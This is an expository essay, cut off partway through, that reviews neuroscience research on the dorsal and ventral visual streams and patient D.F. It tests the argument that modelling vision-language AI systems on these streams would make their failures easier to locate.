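# The dorsal and ventral visual streams as a precedent for modular multimodal AI, and whether separate pathways make failures easier to locate

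## The two visual streams and the argument drawn from them

Neuroscientists commonly describe the visual cortex of primates, including humans, as two pathways that both start in the primary visual cortex, at the back of the head. The ventral stream runs down into the temporal lobe and is usually called the "what" stream because it matters for recognising objects. The dorsal stream runs up into the parietal lobe and is called the "where" or "how" stream because it handles location, motion and the guidance of action. Some designers of artificial intelligence cite this division as a model for systems that handle images and text together. If one part of the system identifies things and another places them in space, they expect to be able to tell from a wrong answer which part failed. This reasoning comes from neurology, where physicians infer the site of an injury from the abilities a patient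 has lost.

### From the retina to the two lobes

Fibres from the retina reach the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus, which sends fibres on to the primary visual cortex (V1), also called the striate cortex. Primates depend heavily on this route. Winawer (2015), in *Visual system architecture*, notes that a mouse keeps much of its vision after damage to it, whereas a monkey or a human goes blind in part of the visual field. Other routes exist, and Goodale and Milner (2006), in *One brain*, count at least ten brain areas that receive input from the eye. One of them, the superior colliculus, helps to turn the eyes and head towards events.

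In *‘What’ and ‘where’ in the human brain*, Ungerleider and Haxby (1994) report that Old World monkeys have thirty or more visual areas, including V1, which cover about half of the cortex. In their account, the ventral stream passes through V1, V2 and V4 to two areas of the inferior temporal lobe, TEO and TE, and its cells respond to features such as colour and shape. The dorsal stream passes through V1, V2, V3 and two motion areas, MT and MST, towards the parietal lobe, and its cells respond to features such as the direction and speed of movement.

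Along both streams, cells further from V1 respond later, and they respond to larger patches of the visual field and more complex properties. A V1 cell acts as a filter on one small patch. On the ventral side, some V4 cells respond only when a stimulus stands out from its background in colour or form. Cells in the inferior temporal lobe respond to the overall shape of an object, and a small proportion of them respond to faces. On the dorsal side, V1 cells respond to the separate components of a moving pattern, while many MT cells respond to the motion of the whole pattern. Many MST cells respond to rotation, or to the growth of an image as an object approaches.

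V1 and V2 belong to both streams, so an injury to these areas impairs both recognition and location. A physician who found both deficits therefore could not conclude that each stream had been damaged separately. The dorsal stream draws mainly on the magnocellular system, one of the two main cell systems in the thalamus, but the ventral stream draws on both the magnocellular and the parvocellular. The split between the streams is therefore not a continuation of the division in the thalamus, contrary to what some researchers once proposed.

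### "What" and "where"

According to *Understanding Cortical Streams from a Computational Perspective*, researchers had shown by the late nineteenth century that primates with parietal damage had trouble localising objects and that those with temporal damage had trouble telling objects apart. In the late 1960s several researchers proposed two visual systems, though they divided them differently. Colwyn Trevarthen, who studied monkeys whose cerebral hemispheres had been surgically disconnected, distinguished an "ambient" system for the space around the body from a "focal" one for fine detail, as *Ambient and focal attention during complex problem-solving* (Guo, Pannasch and colleagues, 2024) recounts. Gerald Schneider found that hamsters with a damaged superior colliculus failed to orient towards things, while those with a damaged visual cortex failed to tell patterns apart. He therefore attributed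 locating things to the superior colliculus, an older structure beneath the cortex.

Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin kept the distinction in 1982 but placed both halves of it in the cortex. Much of their case rested on two tasks, which Baker and Kravitz describe in *Insights from the Evolving Model of Two Cortical Visual Pathways*. In the landmark task, a monkey faced two covered food wells and earned a reward by choosing the one closer to an object. In the object task, the monkey had to choose the correct one of two objects that looked different. Lesions of the parietal cortex impaired the landmark task and spared the object task; lesions of the temporal cortex did the reverse. Neurologists call this a double dissociation. If a single lesion impaired only the object task, that task might simply be harder, so that any damage would affect it first. The opposite result from the second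 lesion makes that explanation hard to sustain.

These results tied two regions to two abilities, but they did not show a pathway leading to either region. To find the pathways, the experimenters used crossed lesions. For example, they destroyed the temporal cortex in the left hemisphere and V1 in the right. The remaining V1 and temporal cortex could then exchange signals only across the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres. The experimenters then cut the callosum. The cut left both areas intact, so the deficit that followed had to come from losing the connection. The same procedure with parietal lesions traced the dorsal stream back to V1. Lesions to different parts of V1 also showed that the ventral stream relies on the centre of the visual field, while the dorsal stream depends equally on the centre and the periphery.

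Brain scanning later extended the account to humans. In experiments that Ungerleider and Haxby review, people matched either faces or positions while a positron emission tomography scanner tracked local blood flow in their brains. Some conditions showed the same small squares with faces inside them for both tasks and changed only the instruction. Matching faces raised blood flow in regions between the occipital and temporal lobes, and matching positions raised it in regions between the occipital and parietal lobes. Where the images were the same, the difference had to come from the task. Blood flow shows which regions are active during a task but not which ones the task needs, so the lesion work is still stronger evidence.

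### From "where" to "how"

The anatomical division between the streams has held up better than the labels "what" and "where". Physiologists had found some cells in the monkey's dorsal stream that were active when the animal reached for a target, and others that were active when it moved its eyes to a target or followed one. These cells fitted the "where" label reasonably well, since reaching and looking both depend on position. But another group of cells fired when the monkey grasped something, and in 1990 Hideo Sakata's laboratory reported that the activity of many of these cells varied with the object's size and shape, which the 1982 scheme had assigned to the ventral stream. Meanwhile, Mel Goodale and David Milner were studying a patient, D.F., who could shape her hand correctly to objects whose shape she could not report.

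Goodale and Milner drew the two findings together in *Separate visual pathways for perception and action* (1992). They proposed that the streams differ in how the brain uses visual information. The ventral stream is used to perceive and identify objects, while the dorsal stream converts visual information into commands for movement, such as opening the hand to the width of a cup. Both streams need information about the cup's size. Goodale and Milner also report a split between perception and action in healthy people who looked into the hollow side of a mask. The observers could not help seeing an ordinary face that bulged towards them, but when asked to flick a small bug-like target off it, they reached to the correct point in space.

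Ungerleider and Haxby were not persuaded, and pointed out that the original model had already given the parietal lobe a part in guiding reaches. They also cited tests of 67 patients with parietal damage, who had trouble judging lengths, distances, orientations and positions, and argued that a movement defect could not explain these errors. That is a fair objection to any version of the 1992 account in which the dorsal stream only steers movement, but it does not explain why grasping cells respond to shape.

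This dispute matters to an engineer who wants to copy the brain. On the 1982 account, the question "Which cup is nearer the lamp?" belongs to the dorsal stream, and it closely resembles the landmark task. On the 1992 account, someone who answers it in words is reporting a perception, which is a job for the ventral stream. A program that answers questions about photographs and never moves anything would have little use for a dorsal stream as the 1992 account describes it.

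Some version of the division remains the standard view. Milner (2017), in *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?*, calls it the current consensus but notes well-documented connections between the streams. Berardi (2026), in *Age-related differences in perceptual and mental imagery abilities*, reports that recent work challenges the streams' complete segregation but not the predominant role of each.

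### Pathway, specialisation, module

People who call two parts of a system "separate" may mean that they are different pathways, that they are functionally specialised, or that they are modules. A pathway is a route through a brain or network with its own processing units, whatever work it does, so a wiring diagram is enough to establish one. Functional specialisation is the degree to which a part matters for one kind of task and not for others. To measure it, researchers have to intervene, by lesioning a brain or ablating (disabling) part of an artificial network. A module is a specialised part that exchanges little information with other parts except through a defined interface. To identify one, researchers need to know what passes between the parts as well as what each one does.

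A network can have two pathways without either one specialising. For example, an engineer might build a network with two branches, A and B, that receive the same photograph of a kitchen, and add a last layer that joins them. If the engineer trains the whole network to name an object and give its position, nothing in that training assigns the naming to A. Each branch may end up doing some of both jobs, so that disabling A makes both the names and the positions slightly less accurate.

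Now suppose the engineer trains A on names and B on positions before joining them, and finds that disabling A ruins the names but not the positions. A is specialised, but if the branches also exchange signals at every layer, it may have come to depend on B to pick out the relevant part of the photograph. A fault in B can then make the network label a kettle as a toaster, and an engineer who saw only the wrong name would look for the fault in A. A becomes a module once the engineer removes the links between the branches, so that A outputs a name, B outputs a pair of coordinates, and nothing else passes between them.

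The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the word "module" a stricter sense in 1983. His central criterion was information encapsulation, which means that a module cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind, even when it would help. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. A person who has just measured the lines still sees them as unequal. The two visual streams do not obviously meet this standard, given the connections between them. Few artificial networks with two branches would meet it either, unless their designers had set out to isolate the branches.

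### Marr's principle of modular design

The idea that modules make a system easier to repair entered vision research before Ungerleider and Mishkin's account. In *Early Processing of Visual Information* (1975), a memo that became a journal article the next year, David Marr of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory set out four principles for designing complex information-processing systems. One was modular design, which means that a large computation should consist of parts as nearly independent of one another as the task allows. Marr later explained that without such parts, a small change in one place affects many others, so every improvement requires compensating changes elsewhere. This makes the system very hard to debug, a problem he thought was as serious for evolution as for a human designer. He did allow weak interactions between modules.

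Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, applied the idea to human vision, with the working assumption that vision is modular to a first approximation. His best example was depth from two eyes. Bela Julesz had made pairs of random-looking dot patterns in which shapes appear in depth when a viewer sees one pattern with each eye. The shapes are not visible in either pattern alone, so the process that recovers depth must be able to work without first recognising anything. Marr also looked for modules in the clinical literature, above all in patients who had lost one narrowly defined ability. He advised caution with such evidence and conceded that his list of modules might be wrong.

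Marr's modules were processes such as stereo vision, motion and texture, which do not correspond to the ventral and dorsal streams. His principle is also only that changing one module has local consequences, whereas the AI designers need to trace a failure back to its cause. When a system gives something the wrong name, there can be several possible causes, even if its parts are cleanly divided.

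### The parts of a vision-language model

The AI systems discussed here are mostly vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and a question and answer in words. In a typical VLM, a vision encoder cuts the image into small squares and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. A 336 × 336 pixel image cut into 14-pixel squares yields 24 × 24 = 576 vectors. A projector, usually a small network, converts these into the format the language model uses for pieces of text, called tokens. The language model receives the converted vectors, called image tokens, in one sequence with the question's tokens and generates its answer one token at a time.

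Attention carries information between tokens, both in the language model and in most vision encoders. The model computes three vectors for each token: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. Token *i* then receives a weighted average of the values of the tokens it can attend to. The weight on token *j* is proportional to exp(*qᵢ* · *kⱼ* / √*d*), where *d* is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The word "left" in a question can therefore receive information from any of the 576 image tokens, which carry both the content of the squares and their positions. A VLM of this kind has a single visual pathway. Some designers add a second, a geometry encoder, which is a network trained to recover depth, camera position or three-dimensional shape.

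### The argument in four premises

The case for copying the two streams in order to make failures easier to locate comes down to this:

1. The visual cortex has two pathways with distinct jobs.
2. Because of this, a neurologist can read the site of damage from the pattern of deficits.
3. Engineers can give AI systems pathways that really do distinct work.
4. Failures in such systems then point to the faulty part better than failures in undivided systems do.

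Each premise can fail independently. The first fails if the streams largely share their jobs. If they do not, the second can still fail, as the crossed-lesion monkeys show. After the last cut, the animals had a working V1 in one hemisphere and a working temporal cortex in the other, yet they performed as if they had lost one of these areas altogether. Someone who had only the test scores would have located the damage in the wrong place. The third premise depends on training, since two branches that are separate on a diagram may end up doing the same work. The fourth makes a comparison, so good results from divided systems alone cannot establish it. It fails if engineers can find faults just as well by examining the internal activity of an undivided model, or if most errors arise where a divided system combines the outputs of its parts.

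The first two premises support the last two only by analogy. Even if the first two were proven, VLMs might not behave the same way. An engineer who demonstrated the last two directly would not need the comparison with the brain.

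## What brain damage showed about the two streams

The second premise, that a neurologist can infer the site of damage from the pattern of deficits, owes much of its appeal to one patient, D.F., whose grasping helped to inspire the 1992 account of the streams. She has taken part in more than 45 published studies. Based on what she could and could not do, researchers argued that damage to her ventral stream had destroyed her perception of shape, while an intact dorsal stream still guided her hand. Repeated brain scans have made it possible to check this attempt to locate the fault.

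### Patient D.F.

In 1988, at age 34, D.F. passed out in the shower from carbon monoxide from a badly vented water heater. When she came out of her coma, she could no longer recognise common objects or even her friends by sight, as Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014) recount in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*. She improved a little but still had visual form agnosia, an inability to identify things by their shape. She sees colours and textures fairly well and can recognise objects by touch. In *DF's Visual Brain in Action*, Whitwell, Milner and colleagues describe an examiner holding up a pencil in front of her. She could not report which way it was pointing, yet she turned her hand correctly to take it.

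Observations like this led to formal tests, one of which used an upright disc with a large slot set at a different angle from trial to trial. D.F.'s reports of the angle had little or no relation to the real one. But she had no difficulty putting her hand or a card through the slot from an arm's length away. Milner notes that on video her hand began to turn the right way as soon as it left the starting position. She also failed when she had to hold a card in place and turn it to match the slot, so her trouble was not just in putting the angle into words.

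The test of width used Efron blocks, which the psychologist Efron devised to test for visual form agnosia. The blocks differ in length and width but have the same surface area, texture, weight and colour, so a patient cannot tell them apart by brightness or weight. When someone reaches for a block, the finger and thumb open wider than necessary, and the opening is widest about three quarters of the way through the reach. This widest opening is larger for wider blocks. Because it occurs before the hand touches the block, it measures the width that the brain has worked out from vision.

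D.F. could not distinguish a square block from an oblong one, but her grip opened wider for wider blocks when she reached for them. On separate trials she was asked to show a block's width with her finger and thumb, without picking it up, and her answers were unrelated to its actual width. She used the same fingers in both tasks, so a problem with her hand cannot explain the difference.

Damage to the posterior parietal lobe can produce roughly the opposite condition, optic ataxia, in which people can describe what they see but reach for it inaccurately. One such patient, R.V., had damage to both parietal lobes. Goodale and colleagues gave D.F. and R.V. flat, irregular shapes with smooth outlines, which can be held securely only if the finger and thumb press on suitable opposite points. D.F. chose good points but could only guess whether two shapes shown together were the same. R.V. could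 tell the shapes apart, but she put her fingers in the wrong places and the shapes often slipped from her grasp.

### Classic and strong dissociations

D.F.'s results alone are a single dissociation, in which a patient fails one task and does well on another. R.V. shows the reverse, so the two women's results together form a double dissociation like the one in the lesioned monkeys.

Neuropsychologists also classify dissociations by how well the less impaired ability has survived. In a classic dissociation, the patient is impaired on one task and scores normally on the other. In a strong or differential dissociation, the patient is impaired on both tasks but far more on one, and the gap between the two scores is much wider than in healthy people.

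The early studies presented D.F. as a classic case. In 2012 Himmelbach, Boehme and Karnath went back to the original data and gave three of the tasks to 20 new healthy people of her age. According to Whitwell and colleagues, D.F.'s grip on the rectangular blocks fell within the normal range, but her choice of contact points on the pebble shapes was worse than the new controls', and she was slightly but significantly worse at posting the card. Her perception was still far worse than her action, so her data met the criterion for a strong dissociation.

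Whitwell and colleagues then reviewed several studies that used Efron blocks and found a modest deficit there too. D.F.'s grip widened with the block, but less than other people's did. Her width estimates stayed at chance across the studies, while the controls' were essentially perfect.

A gap of that size is hard to dismiss, but a strong dissociation supports a weaker inference than a classic one. If D.F. grasped normally, we could reasonably conclude that the damage had missed whatever guides her grasping. With a mild deficit, the damage may have reached the dorsal stream, or the dorsal stream may be intact but lack input it normally receives from the ventral stream. Her trouble with delayed and complex actions gives some support to the second explanation, but her scores on the blocks and the slot cannot distinguish between the two.

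### What the scans found

Scans of D.F.'s brain from the time of the first tests showed lesions on both sides, in the part of the occipital lobe that belongs to the ventral stream, along with the diffuse damage that carbon monoxide often causes. Later scans showed that the ventral lesions were in the lateral occipital cortex, an area involved in recognising the shapes of objects. This area appears to be completely destroyed in both hemispheres, which fits well with D.F.'s loss of shape perception.

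DF's dorsal stream was less healthy than the original account assumed. In 2003 James and colleagues reported a lesion in the left parieto-occipital cortex, a dorsal area where the parietal and occipital lobes meet, and shrinkage nearby in both hemispheres. Ten years later Bridge and colleagues found that the cortex in this region had thinned on both sides. Whitwell and colleagues suspect that the damage has grown since the first scans, which they describe as showing a parieto-occipital lesion only on the left. But Rossit, Harvey and colleagues (2018), in *Impaired peripheral reaching and on-line corrections in patient DF*, point out that the first case report had already noted damage on both sides in 1991, so it may have been there from the start.

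James and colleagues also scanned D.F. while she reached for objects and grasped them. When she grasped, the front of her intraparietal sulcus was strongly active. This dorsal area is also active when monkeys and healthy people grasp. Its activity could hardly depend on her lateral occipital cortex, which no longer worked. But her parieto-occipital cortex showed little or no activity when she reached. Rossit and colleagues add that the grasping activity was mainly in the right hemisphere, whereas healthy people who use their right hand show it mainly in the left. The scans are good evidence that an important part of D.F.'s dorsal stream survived, but not that the whole stream was intact.

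### Reaching in peripheral vision

The location of the dorsal damage matters because Karnath and Perenin had earlier mapped the lesions of 16 people with optic ataxia and compared them with those of other patients who had parietal damage but reached accurately. The damage specific to optic ataxia overlapped most in the parieto-occipital cortex and in the precuneus, part of the parietal lobe. All 16 misreached for targets in peripheral vision on the side opposite the lesion. People with optic ataxia often reach much more accurately when they can look straight at the target, and most tests of D.F. had let her do so.

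In *Pointing in Visual Periphery* (Hesse, Ball and Schenk, 2014), D.F. and nine healthy women of similar age sat in front of a touchscreen and pointed at red dots that appeared about 6, 12 or 18 degrees from its centre. In one condition they could move their eyes freely. The other removed that help by requiring them to keep looking at a cross in the middle of the screen.

When she could move her eyes freely, D.F. pointed as accurately as the control women, except with her right hand at the farthest distance on the right, the side where she has partial vision loss. When she had to keep her eyes on the cross, she was significantly less accurate than the controls at 12 and 18 degrees, on both sides and with both hands, and her finger tended to land too close to the centre. Neurologists usually take this pattern as a sign of optic ataxia from damage to both hemispheres.

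Hesse and Schenk (2013), in *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery*, had already argued from similar results that D.F. is not the complement of a patient with optic ataxia. The evidence from optic ataxia, the other half of the double dissociation, has a similar weakness, which Rossit and colleagues credit Pisella, Rossetti and their co-workers with identifying. Researchers had mostly found these patients' reaching errors in peripheral vision but had tested their perception in central vision. When they tested perception in the periphery, they also found deficits. This criticism applies less to the contrast between D.F. and R.V., because both women had to grasp and compare the same kind of shapes, but that contrast involves only two people.

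Whitwell and colleagues accept that D.F. has dorsal damage and that it probably causes her peripheral errors. They reply that reaching into the periphery may depend on a different parietal network from reaching for something in plain view, and that she may have lost only the network for peripheral reaching. D.F. also scales her grip poorly for objects in the periphery, but they suspect that her misreaching causes this. They cite M.H., a patient with a parieto-occipital lesion on one side, who had a similar problem with his grip but gripped normally when objects were so close that he did not have to reach for them.

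This reply fits the scans, since the area that D.F. uses for grasping is active and the area linked to peripheral reaching is not. But it explains her behaviour by differences between areas within the dorsal stream, so "ventral damaged, dorsal intact" no longer describes her. Hesse and colleagues also object that her errors are as large as those of most well-documented patients with optic ataxia, which makes it hard to treat the damage as minor. They suggest that she points accurately in central vision because she uses the direction of her gaze to locate the target, which she can't do when she has to keep her eyes on a cross.

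Rossit and colleagues found a further sign of optic ataxia in D.F. In a 2008 test, she reached for a white circle that sometimes jumped left or right as her hand set off. Most of the controls' corrections were visible within 250 to 300 milliseconds of the jump. D.F. eventually corrected about four reaches in five, but none of her corrections appeared within 400 milliseconds. Two years later, in a version that let her move her eyes, her corrections were still late, even after the analysis allowed for her generally slower movements.

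D.F.'s deficit does not fully match optic ataxia. When healthy people have to stop reaching as soon as the target jumps, their hands often swerve towards its new position first. I.G., a well-known patient with optic ataxia, never did this, whereas D.F. did it on most trials, though later than the controls. Even so, Rossit and colleagues conclude that D.F. is no longer a suitable case for testing whether perception and action are separate in the brain. They consider it an open question whether visual form agnosia and optic ataxia dissociate, because nobody has yet tested it properly. An older report described D.F.'s peripheral pointing as nearly normal, but it did not specify whether anyone had controlled where she was looking, so it is little help in dating the deficit.

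### Touch and pantomime

Gaze direction could help D.F. find a target, but it would not tell her how wide a block is. Thomas Schenk proposed that she relied on touch when grasping. In a grasping task, a person feels the block's width at the end of every trial, which doesn't happen when the task is only to estimate the width. D.F. might have used what she felt on earlier trials to make up for her poor vision. If so, her grasping would not show that the dorsal stream had computed the width on its own.

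Schenk used a mirror to test D.F.'s grasping in *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF* (2012). She saw the reflection of one of three cylinders of different diameters and reached behind the mirror to where it seemed to stand. When a real cylinder stood there, her grip matched its size normally. When nothing was there, her grip no longer varied with the size of the cylinder she saw. She could see a cylinder in both conditions but could touch one only in the first, so Schenk concluded that touch explained her success.

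Goodale and Milner's group answered that D.F. had been performing a different task. They argued that reaching for an object that cannot be touched is only pretending to grasp, and that pretending depends on a perception of the object, which D.F. lacks. To separate the two explanations, Whitwell and colleagues put a cylinder behind the mirror that stayed the same size while the size of the reflected object changed. D.F. now touched something on every trial, but she could not use touch to learn the width of the object she saw. If Schenk's hypothesis were right, her grip should have failed again, but it matched the visible object as well as the controls' grips did. Her estimates of width also did not improve when she was allowed to handle the object after each one.

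They also criticised Schenk's use of cylinders. A wider cylinder is larger overall, so D.F. could judge its width from its general size, a cue that Efron blocks remove. This would have improved her perceptual scores and made the gap between perception and action look smaller than it is.

The experiment with the unchanging cylinder is strong evidence against the idea that D.F. calibrates her grip by touch from trial to trial. But to explain Schenk's result, Whitwell and colleagues had to add the assumption that the dorsal stream takes full control of a grasp only when the hand ends up touching something. They acknowledge that this is an important modification of the theory. The assumption has some independent support. When healthy people reached for a reflection with nothing behind it, their grips changed with the object's width much as their manual estimates do. *Real-time vision, tactile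 cues, and visual form agnosia* also describes an experiment in which D.F. scaled her grip normally when she pretended to grasp something beside a visible object and her fingers touched the table, which gave her no information about the object's width.

MacNeil and Enns (2024), in *The “What” and “How” of Pantomime Actions*, agree that Schenk's condition without touch was in effect a pantomime. But they describe an emerging view that both streams contribute to pantomimes. If they do, failing at a pantomime is weaker evidence of ventral damage than Goodale and Milner's group assumed.

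Besides touch, the tasks D.F. could do differed from those she could not in how position was defined. Schenk (2006), in *An allocentric rather than perceptual deficit in patient D.F.*, found that she did well on both perceptual tasks and actions when the position that mattered was relative to her hand, and badly on both when it was relative to another object. On this reading, her lesion took away a way of representing space, and "perception" and "action" are the wrong names for what she lost and kept. Assigning a fault to a part of the brain requires first deciding what the failed tasks have in common, and D.F.'s tasks allowed more than one answer.

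### From the deficit to the site of damage

Someone who had only D.F.'s scores for grasping and estimating width might also have placed her damage in V1. Whitwell and colleagues describe a young woman with a V1 lesion in one hemisphere who adjusted her hand to the width of objects she could not perceive. V1 comes before the two streams divide, so her lesion is in neither the inferior temporal nor the parietal lobe. She could probably still adjust her hand because some visual signals reach the parietal lobe by routes that bypass V1. Further tests would distinguish the two women, because D.F. sees colour and texture, while people with this kind of V1 damage report seeing nothing in the affected part of the visual field.

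Another patient, J.S., also supports the link between ventral damage and the loss of shape perception. He has ventral lesions on both sides, closer to the midline than D.F.'s, and he too can grasp objects whose shape he cannot perceive. Ganel and Goodale have since defended D.F.'s dissociation again in *Still holding after all these years*.

Researchers still infer a healthy dorsal stream from good grasping. Lederer, Fimm and colleagues (2025), in *Differential affection of the visual information sub-streams*, describe A.C., a man with visual agnosia and an extensive lesion of the secondary visual cortex. They write that the dorsal stream is usually intact in such patients, and infer this from how well the patients reach and grasp. D.F. also reached and grasped well, but only when she could look at the target. A scan showing a small, well-defined lesion may not rule out effects elsewhere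 in the brain either. *Lesion-network mapping in task-dependent frequencies uncovers remote consequences of focal damage* reports effects far from the injury in S.M., a man with a single lesion near the right lateral occipital cortex.

Brain scans helped change Hesse and Schenk's explanation of D.F.'s pointing errors. In 2013 they knew she had a small parietal lesion in her left hemisphere. Damage on one side should affect one hand or one half of the visual field more than the other, but her errors were much the same with both hands and on both sides. They therefore set aside one-sided optic ataxia and attributed the errors to her ventral damage. In 2014, they and Ball reported the same symmetrical pattern but named damage to the dorsal stream as the most likely cause. By then they could cite a scan by Bridge and colleagues showing that the parietal cortex had thinned in both hemispheres.

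## How much the two streams depend on each other

Hesse and Schenk could at first attribute D.F.'s pointing errors to her ventral damage because the two streams exchange signals, so damage to one can impair work usually credited to the other. The argument's first premise, that the visual cortex has two pathways with distinct jobs, is compatible with a little of this exchange or a lot, but the amount matters for diagnosis. If the streams rarely communicate, a clumsy grasp suggests a fault in the dorsal stream or in something both streams share, such as V1, but if they communicate constantly, the fault may just as well be in the ventral stream.

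### Three possible arrangements

Cloutman's 2013 review, which Milner summarises, sets out three ways the streams might combine their work. Under independent processing, they run in parallel and their results meet only at a late stage, in a region that both reach. Under feedback, later areas send signals back to earlier ones, carrying results from one stream into the other. Under continuous cross-talk, the streams exchange information at many points along the way. Milner expects that the brain uses all three, but most of his evidence concerns cross-talk.

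The anatomy allows the two streams to influence each other. In monkeys, fibres run in both directions between TEO, in the inferior temporal lobe, and the lateral intraparietal area, in the parietal lobe. Other fibres run to TE from the anterior intraparietal area (AIP), the grasping area at the front of the intraparietal sulcus. These links are sparser than those within each stream. The streams also send their output to different places. Dorsal areas connect directly to the superior colliculus and to brainstem structures that control the eyes and limbs. Ventral areas have few or no such connections and lead instead to regions involved in memory, emotion and social behaviour.

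The wiring shows two groups of areas with links between them, but not what the links carry or which tasks depend on them. Researchers turned again to D.F. to investigate those questions.

### Actions that were too complex for D.F.

D.F. could post a card through a single slot, but when Goodale and colleagues gave her a T-shaped object and a T-shaped hole, tilted 30 or 60 degrees from the vertical, she posted it smoothly on only about half the trials. On the others she was almost always wrong by about 90 degrees, the angle between the two bars of a T. Milner infers that her dorsal stream could turn the wrist to match one edge but could not combine two edges into a shape. When she reached for a cross, which has no main axis, her wrist took the same default posture whatever the cross's orientation.

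Another test used transparent discs with holes for the fingers. When the disc had three holes, for the thumb, forefinger and middle finger, D.F. didn't adjust the opening of her grip or the angle of her hand. With two holes, she turned her hand correctly but still did not match her grip to the distance between them. She scaled her grip normally to the gap between two parallel objects, so distance alone was not the difficulty. Milner suggests that relating three or more positions to one another requires the ventral stream, and that putting fingers into holes causes a separate problem because it differs from ordinary grasping.

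She also had trouble with depth when one eye was covered. With both eyes open, she matched her hand to the slant of a square plaque as well as other people did, but with one eye she did much worse, probably because she had to rely on pictorial cues such as perspective, which her ventral damage kept her from using. Another patient with visual form agnosia, S.B., showed the same pattern. In healthy people, Verhagen and colleagues found that activity in AIP and in the lateral occipital cortex became more closely coupled when a task depended more on pictorial cues, so the amount of exchange between the streams apparently changes from one trial to the next.

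Grasping an object depends partly on information that is not in the image. D.F. sizes her grip well when picking up cutlery and tools but often does not hold them in a way that suits their use. People also grip an object according to how heavy they expect it to be, and they learn what to expect from experience. Preliminary tests suggest that D.F. and S.B. lack the visual size-weight illusion, in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier.

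D.F. also has dorsal damage, so her results alone cannot show that missing ventral input causes her failures. The argument is stronger where other patients or healthy people show matching results, as they do for slant and, more clearly, for delayed actions.

### Actions after a delay

In one experiment, D.F. saw an object briefly and, after a delay, had to grasp as if it were still there. Healthy people's grips still varied with the object's width after 30 seconds, but hers no longer did after 2 seconds. Goodale and Milner concluded that the dorsal stream works in real time, and that a delayed grasp depends on a stored perception from the ventral stream.

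Schenk's touch-based explanation could cover this result, because there was no object left to feel. It does not explain eye movements as well. D.F. could look accurately at a visible target, but her accuracy dropped sharply when she had to look at where the target had been. Her pointing was affected similarly. Her errors were like those of healthy people when she responded at once, but three times as large after 10 seconds.

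In 2009 Cohen and colleagues tested the same idea in healthy people with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which briefly disturbs activity in a patch of cortex. Stimulating AIP disrupted both immediate and delayed grasps, while stimulating the lateral occipital cortex disrupted only delayed ones. This suggests that in delayed grasping, ventral areas supply information about the remembered object, which AIP then uses to help shape the hand. If delayed grasping bypassed the dorsal stream, disturbing AIP should not have affected it.

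Some patients with optic ataxia show the opposite effect of delay. Moraresku, Hammer and colleagues (2025) recount in *Neural Dynamics of Visual Stream Interactions During Memory-Guided Actions* that these patients were less impaired after waiting 5 seconds than when they acted immediately, perhaps because stored ventral information made up for the dorsal damage.

Moraresku and colleagues looked for exchange between the two streams using electrodes implanted in the brains of nine people with epilepsy. The patients saw two objects and a central cross, remembered which object was closer to the cross, and moved a joystick to its position after about 4 seconds. The task resembles the landmark task that Ungerleider and Mishkin gave to monkeys, with a delay added. During the delay, activity at 8 to 13 cycles per second rose in both the inferior parietal lobule, on the dorsal side, and the ventral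 temporal cortex. It did not rise in trials without a delay. This suggests that the dorsal stream plays some part in holding the memory, although the same rhythm can reflect the suppression of irrelevant information.

Slower rhythms in the two regions became more synchronised while the patients looked at the objects, waited and responded. The researchers estimated the direction of influence with Granger causality, which measures how much one region's past activity helps to predict another's present activity. The ventral region's influence on the dorsal region rose above its resting level in the second half of the delay before the movement. This fits continuous cross-talk better than a single late meeting point. However, a third region that drove both could produce a similar result. The electrodes were also in different places in different patients, because doctors had chosen the sites for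 medical reasons.

### Dorsal contributions to perception

Information also travels from the dorsal stream to the ventral stream. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in monkeys. Van Dromme and colleagues temporarily inactivated the caudal intraparietal area, a dorsal region that processes three-dimensional structure. Responses to curved surfaces weakened in the inferior temporal cortex, which is part of the ventral stream, as well as in AIP, and the monkeys became worse at telling the surfaces apart. Because the experiment intervened in the dorsal stream, it is much stronger evidence of direction than a correlation between recordings. It also shows that a dorsal fault can cause a perceptual deficit.

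D.F. may benefit from the same route. She can see depth in Julesz's dot patterns, although she cannot identify the shapes that stand out in them. Her judgments of a plaque's slant were also above chance with both eyes open, but not with one eye covered.

In other tests her actions helped her judgements. She could identify a block as square or oblong more often than chance while grasping it, but not when she only looked at it. The advantage disappeared when the blocks differed in shape but not in width, so the grasp had probably given her a clue about width rather than a perception of shape. She could also copy the angle of a line by imagining tracing it, but her drawings became random when she had to start at once. An examiner who saw only the finished drawings might have concluded that she perceived orientation normally.

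Milner thinks that the dorsal stream contributes only simple features such as width, orientation and depth, and that it receives information about complex shape and meaning from the ventral stream. Freud and colleagues argue instead that the dorsal stream computes complex shape on its own, because parietal areas in two people with visual agnosia still responded differently to drawings of possible and impossible objects. Milner replies that the right lateral occipital cortex of both patients also responded differently to the two kinds of drawing and could have sent that information to the dorsal stream.

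### The dispute over visual illusions

Researchers have used visual illusions to look for the division in healthy people. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc looks larger when small circles surround it and smaller when large circles do. Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale published the classic grasping experiment, with 14 participants, in 1995. As *Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion* describes it, people saw two such discs side by side and picked up one if the discs looked equal and the other if they looked different. Their choices followed the illusion, but the opening of the hand stayed close to the disc's real size.

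*How prism adaptation reveals the distinct use of size and positions* points out that in the original data the illusion affected grip about 65% as much as it affected perception, though many later writers took those data to mean that grasping is immune to the illusion. The comparison was also uneven, because people judged two discs against each other but grasped only one. A direct comparison makes the illusion about 50% larger than the sum of its effects on two discs judged separately, according to *The functional subdivision of the visual brain* (Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues, 2016). Correcting for this would raise the effect on grip from 65% to nearly 100% of the effect on perception.

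Goodale's group proposed that the hand was avoiding the circles as if they were obstacles. In the usual display, the large circles leave a gap wide enough for the fingers, while the small ones are so close that the hand has to open around all of them. This could produce a difference in grip that might be mistaken for an effect of the illusion. An experiment with 18 people supported the idea, and one with 52 people contradicted it.

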